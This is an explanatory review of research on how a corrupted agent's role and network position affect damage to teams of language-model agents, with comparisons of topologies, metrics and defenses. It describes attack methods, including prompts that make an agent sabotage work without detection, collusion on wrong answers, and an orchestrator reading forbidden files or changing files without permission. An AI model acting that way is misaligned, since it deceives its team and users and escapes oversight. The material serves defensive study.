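# How the role and network position of a corrupted agent affect the damage to a team of language models

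## What do role, position and damage mean in a team of language models?

A multi-agent system is a group of language models that work on one task by sending each other messages. Each member, called an agent, has a job, written instructions (its system prompt) and sometimes tools, such as a database or the ability to write files. Developers build such teams for programming, customer service, medical questions and trading. Frameworks such as AutoGen, LangGraph and MetaGPT let them set each agent's role and which agents it can message. Often, all the agents run on the same model and differ only in their instructions.

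One bad agent can spoil the work of the whole team. According to *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026), an attacker can get in through the user's input, a poisoned tool or document, a hijacked agent, or the message channel. An agent may also simply be bad at its job. Experimenters imitate all of these problems by corrupting an agent, which means altering its instructions or messages so that it works against the task. They then measure how much worse the team does and ask whether the agent's role and position in the network predict the damage.

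### One team in four networks

A software team might have four agents: a planner that breaks a request into steps, a coder that writes the program, a reviewer that looks for mistakes, and an orchestrator that assigns the subtasks and gathers the results. These jobs are the agents' roles. Each agent also has a position, which describes which agents it receives messages from, which agents it can send messages to, and how far it is from the final answer. The pattern of who may send messages to whom is the topology, and the same four agents can be arranged in many topologies.

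In a chain, which some papers call "linear", each agent passes its work to the next, and only the last one answers. For example, the orchestrator passes the request to the planner, the planner writes to the coder, the coder writes to the reviewer, and the reviewer releases the program. In a star, the orchestrator is the hub and exchanges messages with the other three agents, the leaves, which never write to each other. In a hierarchy, a higher agent directs or judges the work of lower ones. For example, the orchestrator briefs the planner, and the planner directs the coder and the reviewer, who also swap drafts. The work then goes back up to the orchestrator, which accepts or rejects it. In a fully connected network, every agent exchanges messages with every other agent, and the team needs a rule, often a majority vote, to settle on one answer.

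The table shows how many other agents each agent exchanges messages with. The last column shows the decider, which is the agent or vote that produces the final answer.

| Network | Orchestrator | Planner | Coder | Reviewer | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reviewer |
| Star | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Orchestrator |
| Hierarchy | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Orchestrator |
| Fully connected | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Vote of all four |

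An agent's job, number of connections and power to decide can vary independently. The orchestrator has the same job in every row, but in the chain it has one contact and no control over the team's output. In the hierarchy it has the fewest contacts and the planner has the most, but the orchestrator decides. A designer could also put the coder at the hub of the star. However, people who draw these diagrams tend to give the orchestrator's job, the most connections and the power to decide to the same agent.

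Papers do not use the names of networks consistently. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses "mesh" for a five-agent network in which each agent receives messages from three of the other four. The mesh of Li and colleagues has all twenty possible one-way channels among five agents, so it is fully connected. "Hierarchy" is even less precise. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) formally define it as a tree of one-way links, but they also describe it as a mixture of one-way and mutual communication, and one of their examples is a debate between two agents in front of a judge.

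A communication graph doesn't fully describe a team. Chataigner and colleagues also specify the order in which the agents speak and the rule that picks the final answer. In their star network, the hub speaks first, the leaves reply, and the hub speaks again to decide. Li and colleagues add that a graph shows only which messages are possible, and that a channel may carry facts the receiver already has. In their customer-service team, each agent sees only the records its role requires, so the others can't easily check a false message from the database agent. In their software team, every agent can check messages against the same specification.

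### Why the orchestrator is a poor test case

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes how an orchestrator works in deployed frameworks. The orchestrator reads the user's request, draws up a plan, assigns each step to the most suitable agent and tracks progress. The paper calls it a single point of failure, which is a reasonable reading of the design but does not show which of the orchestrator's powers makes it one.

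In an experiment from *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents answered the same question, read each other's answers and revised their own. An orchestrator handed out the task, composed the final answer and controlled the tools that change files. The experimenters added malicious instructions to the orchestrator's prompt, telling it to ignore the other agents and return a particular wrong answer. Every answer that had been right without the attack came out wrong. The design nearly guaranteed this result, which *MADBench* treats as a baseline for direct control. The experiment measures the orchestrator's power to decide the final answer, but not the damage it could have done through its connections, or through the way it set the task, if an uncorrupted agent had given the final answer.

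Liu and colleagues used the orchestrator's other powers for other goals. The orchestrator slipped an extra order into agents' subtasks to make them read forbidden files, and it called the tool itself to change a file without permission. An experiment that gives an orchestrator a general instruction to do harm, and then looks only at the team's answer, cannot separate the powers even to this extent.

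Researchers can avoid this problem in two ways. In the main comparison of their study of six agent systems, Huang and colleagues corrupted agents that did not make the final decision. For instance, they made the coder faulty while a tester gave the final result. Chataigner and colleagues, in their study of five networks, tampered with the hub's opening message but not its final answer.

### Rewriting the instructions or replacing the messages

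Most experimenters corrupt an agent by rewriting its instructions. Kavathekar and colleagues add malicious text to one agent's system prompt and leave the others untouched. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, pick a wrong answer at random, present it to the agent as its own belief, and tell the agent to keep defending it and rebutting its peers. Huang and colleagues use a language model to do the rewriting. The model reads an agent's profile, lists ways to do that agent's work badly without detection, and writes a new profile that keeps the original duties.

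This method sets the agent's aim and corrupts it for the whole conversation, so it can argue back when another agent objects. The model still determines what the agent sends. Huang and colleagues point out that no prompt can guarantee, for example, syntax errors in 20 percent of a program's lines. Some of their rewritten agents made no errors because the prompt also demanded stealth. Others gradually lost track of the sabotage and made the corrections that other agents requested.

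Another way to corrupt an agent is to leave its instructions alone and alter its messages before they reach the other agents. A second tool from Huang and colleagues intercepts messages and corrupts a chosen share of them; by default it damages a fifth of the lines in every message. Chataigner and colleagues replace an agent's answer in a given round with a complete answer written in advance. They prefer this to prompting because what a prompted agent passes on is "not fully controlled". Li and colleagues, strictly speaking, corrupt a link rather than an agent, because they rewrite the messages on one channel at a time and the sender's other recipients still get the true message.

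Replacement determines where and when the false content enters. It also determines the exact wording if the text is prewritten, but not if a language model composes the error, as in the other two studies. It doesn't control what happens next. The agent whose message was replaced still works properly, so it will readily repair the damage if another agent complains. Huang and colleagues describe a program that already had a bug when they planted further errors in it. The second agent noticed a planted error and asked for a fix, and the repair also removed the original bug, so the sabotage improved the result.

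The choice of method affects the measured damage differently for different models. Huang and colleagues found that replacing messages lowered the average score of teams running on GPT-3.5 by 12.12 points out of 100, while rewriting instructions lowered it by 11.42. With GPT-4o, the drops were 11.28 and 18.22 points. They suggest that the stronger model follows harmful instructions more faithfully. A stronger model need not make the whole team more fragile, though. When three of the five debaters in Liu and colleagues' experiment colluded on a wrong answer, they overturned 28.30 percent of the team's right answers with GPT-4o, 6.90 percent with GPT-5 and 3.28 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Because every agent changed model at once, it is unclear from these figures whether the saboteurs became less effective or their colleagues and the orchestrator became more careful.

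### What counts as damage

The simplest measure of damage is the accuracy drop, the fall in the team's task score in percentage points. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a decline of 29.7 percent for a star network with one attacker, but that figure is relative to the starting score. The score fell from 95.03 to 66.80, a drop of 28.23 percentage points. The score is also an average over the individual agents' answers, so it does not measure how often the team as a whole would have answered wrongly.

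Attack success rate sounds more standardised than it is. For Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues it is a share of tasks:

attack success rate = tasks right without the attack and wrong with it ÷ tasks right without the attack

Abedini and colleagues instead measure damage to individual sound agents. They take the questions that every sound agent answers correctly when no attacker is present, and count how often a sound agent starts such a question with the right answer and ends with a wrong one. Kavathekar and colleagues count an attack as successful when the team carries out the attacker's harmful action, such as calling a malicious tool, whether or not the team completes the original task.

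Chataigner and colleagues introduced decision divergence, the share of decisions that change when a message is corrupted, compared with the same run without the corruption. It counts changes for better and for worse alike, because accuracy can hide many changes. If five answers go from right to wrong and five others from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. Decision divergence needs a reference level, since some models change their answers between two uncorrupted runs. Another measure is the share of uncorrupted agents that come to believe the false claim, which describes how far the error spreads but does not directly measure the team's output.

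A hypothetical run shows how much these measures can differ. Our software team, connected in a star network, answers ten multiple-choice questions about a program. The corrupt coder argues for one false answer to each question, and the orchestrator chooses the team's answer.

| Questions | Team's answer without corruption | Team's answer with corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Right | Wrong: the coder's false answer |
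| 4 to 8 | Right | Right |
| 9 | Wrong | Right, after a second look |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong, with a different wrong answer |

Suppose also that the three sound agents all answer questions 1 to 8 correctly without the corruption, and that they start with the right answers to those questions in the corrupted run too. The orchestrator adopts the coder's false answer only on questions 1 to 3, and the planner and the reviewer never adopt it.

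The team's score falls from eight to six, an accuracy drop of 20 points (or 25 percent, as Yu and colleagues calculate it). Three of the eight right answers turned wrong, so the attack success rate is 37.5 percent. Five of the ten answers changed, so decision divergence is 50 percent. Three of the sound agents' thirty final opinions are the coder's false answer, so the adoption rate is 10 percent. Counting attack success over individual agents, as Abedini and colleagues do, gives three switches out of twenty-four, or 12.5 percent. Counting harmful actions gives zero.

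If the reviewer is corrupted instead, and the same three answers turn wrong while nothing else changes, accuracy drops by 30 points, the attack success rate is again 37.5 percent, and decision divergence is 30 percent. Corrupting the reviewer therefore does more damage than corrupting the coder when measured by accuracy, less when measured by divergence, and the same when measured by attack success rate.

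Measures of damage also diverge in real experiments. In the debates of Liu and colleagues, three colluders among five agents overturned 28.30 percent of the right answers, yet at most 3.26 percent of the honest agents who began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. In one example, two honest agents started with the right answer and then retreated to "inconclusive" and "ambiguous", which was enough for the orchestrator to return the colluders' answer. The 28.30 percent is consistent with 15 overturned answers out of 53. Since the set held 100 questions, accuracy would have dropped by at most 15 points.

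An attack can also change what agents believe more than it changes the team's results. *Colosseum* (2026) describes agents that arrange meetings while several adversaries repeat one false claim, for example that a certain colleague is away all week. Belief in the claim rose roughly in step with the number of adversaries, but the team's joint reward for its schedule changed less.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a similar complaint about attacks on single models. One published comparison gave a new attack a success rate of 89 percent and its rival 31 percent. However, the new attack's score was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the rival's on a single response. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392. Judges are a further source of error.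 If two systems each fail half the time, a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on both can still report failure rates of 60 and 46 percent, if it errs towards finding failure in one and towards missing it in the other. This matters for teams as well, because Kavathekar and colleagues rely partly on a language model to judge success.

Ranking a hub from one paper against a reviewer from another therefore makes sense only if the measure, the model and the way of corrupting the agent all match. Comparing two positions within one paper is much safer but can still be unfair. For example, when Chataigner and colleagues corrupt the hub of a star, they average the network-wide divergence over the leaves' replies and the hub's final decision. When they corrupt a leaf, they count only the hub's final decision, because no other agent replies afterwards.

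## Which team structure loses least when an ordinary member is corrupted?

Huang and colleagues compared structures using the same models, tasks and ways of corrupting an agent. Hierarchies lost least when one agent was corrupted, with their average score falling by 5.5 points out of 100, compared with 10.5 points for flat teams and 23.7 for linear ones. In a flat team, as the paper defines it, all agents talk in both directions and none is in charge.

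The paper first appeared in 2024 and was published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Its teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are far behind the models of late 2026, so its scores are out of date. The ranking of structures might still hold if it comes from the structures rather than the models.

### Six systems with one corrupted worker

The study used six existing agent systems, two for each structure.

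| Structure | System | How the team works | Agents | Corrupted agent | Final agent | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | Imitates a software company with fixed procedures | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer | All four |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | Analyst, coder and tester work in turn | 3 | Coder | Tester | Code only |
| Flat | Camel | A "user" agent instructs an assistant and asks for corrections | 2 | Assistant | User | All four |
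| Flat | SPP | One model plays several characters | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant | Code only |
| Hierarchical | MAD | Two debaters argue before a judge | 3 | Debater | Judge | All four |
| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | Recruited experts solve the task and a critic checks it | 4 | Solver | Critic | All four |

The four tasks were writing 164 short Python programs, solving 50 arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translating 100 ambiguous Chinese sentences, and choosing the better of two chatbots' answers in 80 cases. Each task was scored from 0 to 100. Huang and colleagues corrupted one agent at a time, either by rewriting its instructions or replacing its messages with damaged ones, without telling the other agents.

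The table below gives the fall in each structure's average score, in points.

| Model and method | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rewritten instructions | 17.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5, replaced messages | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten instructions | 37.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, replaced messages | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The structures rank in the same order in every row. Different starting scores can't explain this, because the uncorrupted teams scored almost the same, between 53.0 and 55.6 with GPT-3.5 and between 67.2 and 67.8 with GPT-4o. However, the linear teams' average loss depends heavily on one row, where they fell from 67.2 to 30.1 with GPT-4o and rewritten instructions. Without that row, their average loss would be 19.3 points.

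The abstract of a 2025 preprint reports the same result as drops of 9.2 percent for hierarchical teams, 26.0 percent for flat teams and 31.2 percent for linear teams, and its conclusion gives 12.1 and 9.2 percent for hierarchical teams. These percentages all match the GPT-3.5 results alone, expressed as a share of the starting score. For example, replacing messages lowered the hierarchical teams' score of 53.00 by 4.88 points, or 9.2 percent, and rewriting instructions lowered it by 6.43 points, or 12.1 percent. The 5.5 figure is an average in points over both models and both methods.

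### Code suffers most, and some teams improve

The type of task mattered about as much as the structure. Code generation lost 22.6 points on average, mathematics 9.9, text evaluation 5.4 and translation 4.7. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the rigour each task demands, since one wrong line can make a program fail every test, while a translation with one odd phrase still earns most of its score. They add that agents often overlook errors in the more subjective tasks because those tasks have no strict standard to check against.

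The paper lists 11 cases in which the corrupted team did better than the uncorrupted one, out of 72 combinations (18 pairings of the six systems with their tasks, two models and two methods of corruption). Replacing messages produced ten of these improvements, and rewriting instructions produced one. MAD accounts for six, Camel for three and AgentVerse for two, while neither linear system improved. The largest gain was 12.1 percent, for MAD with GPT-3.5 on text evaluation.

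One proposed explanation is double checking, as with the program whose repair also removed an older bug. The other is divergent thinking. Debaters that run on the same model can get stuck repeating themselves, and a strange message breaks the repetition. This would also explain why rewriting an agent's instructions almost never helped, since the agent then tries to hide its errors and still produces them with the same model as its colleagues.

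The repaired program is an example of double checking, but divergent thinking is more of an interpretation. Some of the gains may also be due to chance. Nine of the 11 were in translation or text evaluation, where corruption had little effect, and in text evaluation a single changed verdict moves the score by 1.25 points.

Eight of these 11 gains occurred in hierarchical systems, where they offset losses on other tasks. The hierarchy's average loss of 5.5 points is therefore smaller than its average loss on the tasks where performance fell.

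### How much of the ranking comes from the mix of tasks?

The linear and flat groups each include a system that only writes code, but the hierarchical group does not. Corruption hurts code the most of any task, so this difference could make hierarchies look better than they are.

The effect depends on how the averages weigh the tasks. Huang and colleagues say only that they averaged across all four. However, their results fit together if each pair of system and task counts once. There are then five linear pairs, five flat pairs and eight hierarchical ones, and the overall loss is

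(5 × 23.7 + 5 × 10.5 + 8 × 5.5) ÷ 18 = 11.9 points.

Six of the 18 pairs involve code and four involve each of the other tasks. Calculating the overall loss from the task figures gives nearly the same result:

(6 × 22.6 + 4 × 9.9 + 4 × 5.4 + 4 × 4.7) ÷ 18 = 12.0 points.

(The preprint's table of tasks implies smaller losses, of 14.3 points for code, 7.6 for mathematics, 1.9 for translation and 0.5 for text evaluation. Those would give an overall loss of only 7.0, so they don't fit its own table of structures.)

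If this reading is right, code makes up 40 percent of the linear and flat averages but 25 percent of the hierarchical one. The paper gives enough detail to correct for this in one condition, GPT-3.5 with replaced messages. The five linear pairs lost 86.8 points in total, including 35.3 that Self-collaboration lost on code. Without Self-collaboration, the linear average falls from 17 points to about 13, which is MetaGPT's average over the four tasks. The same calculation lowers the flat average from 14 points to about 10, which is Camel's average, and the hierarchical average stays at 5. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for some of the hierarchy's advantage in this condition, but not all of it.

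### What happens on code alone

Looking only at code avoids the weighting problem. The next table shows each system's score on the Python problems with GPT-3.5, and how many points it lost when every message from one agent contained errors. The middle columns cover semantic errors, which leave a program that looks fine but does the wrong thing, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0. The last column covers syntax errors, which break the rules of the programming language.

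| System | Structure | Score without corruption | Loss, 20% of lines wrong | Loss, 60% of lines wrong | Loss, 20% of lines with syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0 | 23.2 | 43.3 | 20.7 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2 | 35.3 | 57.9 | 0.6 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 32.9 | 51.8 | 19.5 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 30.4 | 49.3 | 36.5 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2 | 8.5 | 14.8 | Gain of 4.9 |
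| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6 | 23.2 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

When a fifth of the lines are wrong, hierarchies still lose least, but flat teams do no better than linear ones. The two hierarchies differ a lot, and much of their lead on code comes from MAD. The other, AgentVerse, lost as many points as MetaGPT, a linear system, but this was a smaller share of its score (32 percent against 46) because it started higher.

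The column for heavier damage is better evidence for hierarchies. With 60 percent of lines wrong, the two hierarchies, MAD and AgentVerse, still solved 47 and 38 percent of the problems, while the other four systems solved between 7 and 18 percent. Since both hierarchies beat all four of the others, one unusual system is unlikely to explain the difference.

The ranking is different for syntax errors. The linear systems lost 10.7 points on average, the hierarchies 12.2 and the flat systems 28.0. Self-collaboration was almost unharmed because it runs its programs through an external compiler, which catches broken code no matter which agent wrote it. AgentVerse, which has a critic at the top, lost 29.3 points, so for this type of error the compiler mattered more than the team's structure.

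### What else differed between the structures

Two systems per structure is a small sample, and the systems also differ in other ways, such as team size. A single corrupted agent is half of Camel but only a fifth of MetaGPT. Larger teams did not always lose less, though, since MetaGPT, the largest team with a fixed size, lost the same share of its code score as Self-collaboration, which has three agents.

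The flat systems are unusual examples of flat teams. SPP is one model playing several characters, so its members are not separate agents. Camel has only two agents, and the "user" gives the assistant instructions, so the team effectively has a leader. Camel's prompts for code also tell the assistant to copy out its program word for word once the user declares the task finished. The user can keep asking for corrections until then, but the assistant, which is the corrupted agent, writes out the final program.

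Huang and colleagues also had to rewrite some of the prompts because not every system was built for all four tasks. MetaGPT was designed to develop software, but in these tests its engineer and reviewer also had to translate Chinese and judge chatbots. A linear team designed for translation might have lost less performance when its translator was corrupted.

The most important limit is that this result applies only to hierarchies with a sound top agent. The corrupted agent was a debater in MAD and a solver in AgentVerse, while the judge and the critic stayed sound. The same paper's smaller test of other roles found more harm from corrupting agents that hand out work. However, that test covered only Camel and MetaGPT, so neither test measured the effect of corrupting a hierarchy's judge.

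However, a sound final agent can't fully explain the hierarchy's advantage, because the linear teams also had one, a tester, and they lost most. The paper's explanation is that the higher-level agent in a hierarchy sees several versions of the answer from agents that did the same subtask. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because no two systems differ only in whether they have such an agent.

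### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

An ideal replication would use current models, give every team the same number of agents and the same task, and vary only the team structure. The closest studies each vary something else too. Chataigner and colleagues use five identical agents throughout, but none of their five networks has agents competing in front of a judge.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) keeps the agents' specialist roles the same and connects them as a star, a chain or a mesh. It measures how often teams carry out harmful tasks, not how much one corrupted member lowers a score. On BrowserART, a set of tasks for agents that use a web browser, the star completed 31.0 percent of the harmful tasks, the chain 16.0 percent and the mesh 7.0 percent. On RedCode-Gen, where the task is to write harmful programs, the chain completed the most at 42.5 percent, followed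 by the mesh at 20.6 percent and the star at 17.5 percent. The chain also did worst on OS-Harm, a set of tasks for agents that operate a computer. Because the ranking changes this much between tasks even when the roles are fixed, a ranking averaged over four tasks deserves some caution.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) finds that teams with built-in verification contain errors better than teams whose agents work independently and have their outputs combined. This is consistent with the hierarchy result, but the study covers ordinary mistakes, not deliberate corruption, and a team can have verification without a hierarchy.

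Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, do hold the number of agents, the number of links and the prompts fixed. In each round of discussion, every agent has a probability *p* of giving a random answer. If F(*p*) is the team's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

R = (1 ÷ F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(*p*) d*p*.

A hierarchical network was more resilient than a centralised one. Resilience here is the average accuracy over all error rates, as a share of the accuracy without errors, so a team that never lost accuracy would score 1.

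This supports the ranking less than it seems to. The errors are random and can affect any agent, and the final answer combines all the agents' responses, so the hierarchical network's advantage did not come from having a sound agent at the top with the power to decide. *ResMAS* also tested 30 random networks on a chess task and found that resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons between teams of different sizes.

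*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the hierarchy result. The study compared flat, sequential and hierarchical teams on 100 web, software and office tasks, using DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, with runs matched by task, model and fault. When messages were faulty, flat teams completed 53.0 percent of tasks, sequential teams 3.3 percent and hierarchical teams 3.2 percent.

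In this study, the "flat" team is a chain with an extra channel that sends the worker's evidence straight to the agent that decides, and the "hierarchy" is a supervisor with a single worker. The faults affect messages in transit, and several delay or lose a message. When a fault corrupted the evidence on its way to the next agent, the flat team's success rate was 42.3 points higher than the sequential team's and 41.3 points higher than the hierarchy's, because an undamaged copy arrived through the other channel. When the fault occurred earlier, before the channels split, the difference was less than one point.

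The scoring is also strict. Some tasks count as failures if the required evidence is missing, even when the answer is right, which helps explain success rates as low as 3 percent.

A corrupted worker would probably remove the flat team's advantage, since it would send the same false evidence through both channels. The hierarchy's poor result is more relevant to Huang and colleagues' work. The supervisor was uncorrupted and made the final decision, but it relied on one worker's evidence and had no second version to compare it with. MAD's judge, by contrast, heard two debaters, only one of whom was corrupted.

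## Why does a sound agent at the top limit the damage?

Huang and colleagues suggest that a top agent sees several versions of the same answer. If so, it can compare them, and where they differ, at least one must be wrong. The top agent also makes the final decision, so a corrupted agent below it has to get its version chosen over the others, whereas in a chain it can just pass its version on.

Not every hierarchy lets the top agent compare answers. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) distinguishes redundant solving, in which all agents tackle the same problem, from divide-and-conquer, in which each takes a different part. MAD's debaters solve the same problem. The planner, coder and reviewer in our software team divide the work, so their orchestrator receives only one program and has no other to compare it with.

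### A small calculation

Suppose a corrupted agent's answer is always wrong and a sound agent's attempt is right 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that sound agents make mistakes independently and that no two wrong answers are the same. The first team is a chain in which one agent writes the answer and two sound agents check it in turn. Each checker corrects a wrong answer 30 percent of the time and never spoils a right one. In the second team, three agents attempt the task and a sound judge picks any answer that two of them share, or a random one if all three differ.

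With a corrupted writer, the chain gets the right answer only if a checker catches the error:

1 − (1 − 0.3)² = 0.51.

With one corrupted agent out of three, the judge always chooses correctly if both sound agents are right, and has one chance in three if only one of them is:

0.8² + (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.75.

| Team | Right without corruption | Right with one corrupted agent | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
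| Chain with two checkers | 90.2% | 51.0% | 39.2 points |
| Three attempts and a judge | 92.8% | 74.7% | 18.1 points |

The judge's team loses less than half as much as the chain, but only because the chain's checkers are poor. If each checker caught 53 percent of errors, the chain would lose slightly less than the judge's team. A judge that always recognised a lone right answer would bring the corrupted team up to 96 percent.

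The assumption that agents make mistakes independently is doubtful. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that the classic argument for majority voting depends on it, but language models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes don't always help a saboteur. If all the sound agents were always right or wrong together, the judge's team would score 80 percent with or without one corrupted member. A saboteur is dangerous when it argues for the mistake its colleagues are most likely to make. If either sound agent then makes that mistake, the wrong answer has a majority, so the team is right only when both sound agents are, which happens 64 percent of the time.

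### Can a chain recover if its agents check more?

If the catch rate matters this much, better checking should limit the damage in a chain without turning it into a hierarchy. Huang and colleagues tried two ways of adding checks. The "Challenger" is a passage in each agent's instructions that warns of a malicious agent in the team and tells the agent to label the incoming message "safe" or "unsafe" before starting its own work. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads every message and rewrites any that seems to contain deliberate errors.

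The table shows the results for Self-collaboration, one of the linear teams, on the Python problems.

| Condition | No safeguard | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Replaced messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Rewriting the coder's instructions lowered the team's score by 32.9 points, and the two safeguards together recovered 31.7 of them, which is the 96.4 percent recovery that the paper reports. The same calculation gives 93 percent for replaced messages. The safeguards barely lowered the score when no agent was corrupted, so false alarms can't have done much harm.

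These results support the view that checking, rather than hierarchy itself, limits the damage. The team was still a chain, and no agent received a second attempt to compare with the first. The Inspector has some of a top agent's power, because it can overwrite anyone's message. But the Challenger, which has none of that power, recovered by itself 83 percent of the loss from rewritten instructions and 88 percent of the loss from replaced messages.

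However, agents with the safeguards were warned to expect a saboteur, while agents in the main experiment were not. Huang and colleagues also tested the safeguards only on code, and only in Self-collaboration and Camel. They didn't try the reverse experiment, which would keep a hierarchy's judge but show it a single answer. The claim that comparison protected MAD is therefore still an inference.

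A small test suggests that a leader may also help. When four GPT-3.5 agents solved the arithmetic problems in a star with one leader, corruption lowered their score from 36% to 30% or 28%, depending on the method. In a fully connected team, the score fell from 28% to 20% or 16%. There were only 50 problems, so the star lost just one fewer problem than the fully connected team with one method and two fewer with the other.

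### How well do top agents compare answers?

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary mistakes rather than sabotage. In one experiment, a committee of five agents answered medical questions and then reviewed each other's answers. When the most common first answer was wrong but at least one agent had the right one, the committee still reported that wrong answer in 73.25 percent of cases. Pooling the arguments anonymously reduced this to 59.61 percent.

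They also asked a judge to rank anonymous solutions to 15,336 questions. On questions the models rarely got right, the judge did worse than chance, ranking wrong solutions above right ones more than half the time. Its ranking improved steeply as right answers became more common. The pattern persisted when every set contained two right solutions and six wrong ones, so it wasn't just because the judge saw more right answers on easier questions. Hard questions seem to produce wrong solutions that are difficult to tell from right ones, so a judge gives the best protection on questions the team could usually answer anyway.

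Still, having a judge read the solutions was better than only counting votes. On the same stored answers, a majority vote was right 63.82 percent of the time, compared with about 70.9 percent for a rule that combined the vote with the judge's ranking.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) directly tested sound top agents against a corrupted member. An orchestrator could consult four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal, and then decide whose advice to follow and which agents could change files. When it consulted all four, it adopted unsafe advice in 33.5 percent of the tasks where at least one subagent gave some, compared with 63.8 percent when it could choose how many to consult. This fits the explanation that receiving several versions helps the top agent.

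The protection was far from complete, though. When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0 percent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0 percent. In 48.8 percent of tasks, none of the four gave evidence against another's response, so the orchestrator had no open disagreement to resolve. Even when another subagent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrator acted on the harmful response 72.0 percent of the time, averaged across 16 combinations of model and agent software.

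### When the top agent sees only one version

A top agent that reads a single report is in the same position as a checker in a chain. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a checker does in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One agent drafted an answer, and a second agent, which had the relevant documents or database description, gave the final answer. The study compared the second agent's answers with and without the draft.

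Across five sets of questions and five models in the second position, the second agent got wrong 11.1 percent of the questions it had answered correctly alone once it read the draft. In the worst combination, this figure was 32 percent. Most of this harm came from wrong drafts. On 92 database questions that GPT-4o mini had answered wrongly as the drafter, it got 17 right when it worked alone as the second agent, but only 6 after reading the draft. That is a catch rate of 7 percent, far below the 30 percent assumed above, although these questions were hard for this model.

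In 77 of 82 overturned answers that Gong and colleagues examined, the second agent had adopted the drafter's particular mistake. Annotated reasoning from two stronger models showed agents citing the right evidence and then following the wrong draft. Neither letting the agent answer before it saw the draft nor telling it to prioritize the evidence solved the problem. Pointing to the exact location of the error helped most, but that requires someone who already knows where it is.

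This looks inconsistent with the success of the Challenger, which is also only an instruction. The results may differ because the Challenger makes the agent judge the message in a separate step before it begins its own task. This is a guess, because the tasks and models also differ.

Huang and colleagues' two hierarchies fit the same pattern. MAD, whose judge compares two debaters, lost 14 percent of its code score, while AgentVerse, whose critic checks a single solution, lost 32 percent. However, the two systems also differ in other ways. A proper test would give the same judge one, two and then three versions, one of them corrupted, and none of these studies does that.

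An orchestrator that asks for several versions may not receive them. Mao and colleagues ran their orchestrators in three agent frameworks. Even when the software had launched every subagent the orchestrator asked for, a safer response was visible to the orchestrator in 65.6 percent of tasks in OpenCode but only 20.0 percent in OpenClaw.

### When only the corrupted agent has the facts

Comparison also fails if the other agents lack the information needed to contradict a lie, as in the customer-service team of Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues expect corruption to do the most harm on channels that carry decisive information available nowhere else.

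A judge that trusts agreement may also discard correct information when only one honest agent has it. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-agent team that prepares software for release. One agent passes on the name of a verified software image, another names a different image, and the third combines their reports. The third agent's result is complete and valid but omits the verified image.

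To measure how often this happens, they planted an identifying string in one agent's material and checked whether it survived each handoff. In networks where several branches meet at one agent, handoffs lost the string 1.6 to 5.0 times as often as in a chain, depending on the model. In many of the failures they examined, the string arrived from one branch and disappeared when the agent merged the reports.

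The experiment used small models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and each task was written for a particular network, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. It also measured lost facts rather than false ones, so it doesn't show how often a sound top agent accepts a lie from the only member who could know the truth. It does suggest that distrusting any member whose report differs from the others' would be a poor defence in teams that divide their information.

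### When the judge has the same blind spots

When all the agents run on the same model, an error that looks right to the coder may also look right to the critic. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) tested teams of a planner, an executor and a critic, all on one model, by inserting misleading material into what the planner read. With GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, the critic approved at least 95 percent of the resulting plans. Two separate judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, then rated how well plans matched the user's goal. Plans made without the attack scored 1.0 on average, while the approved plans made under attack scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama.

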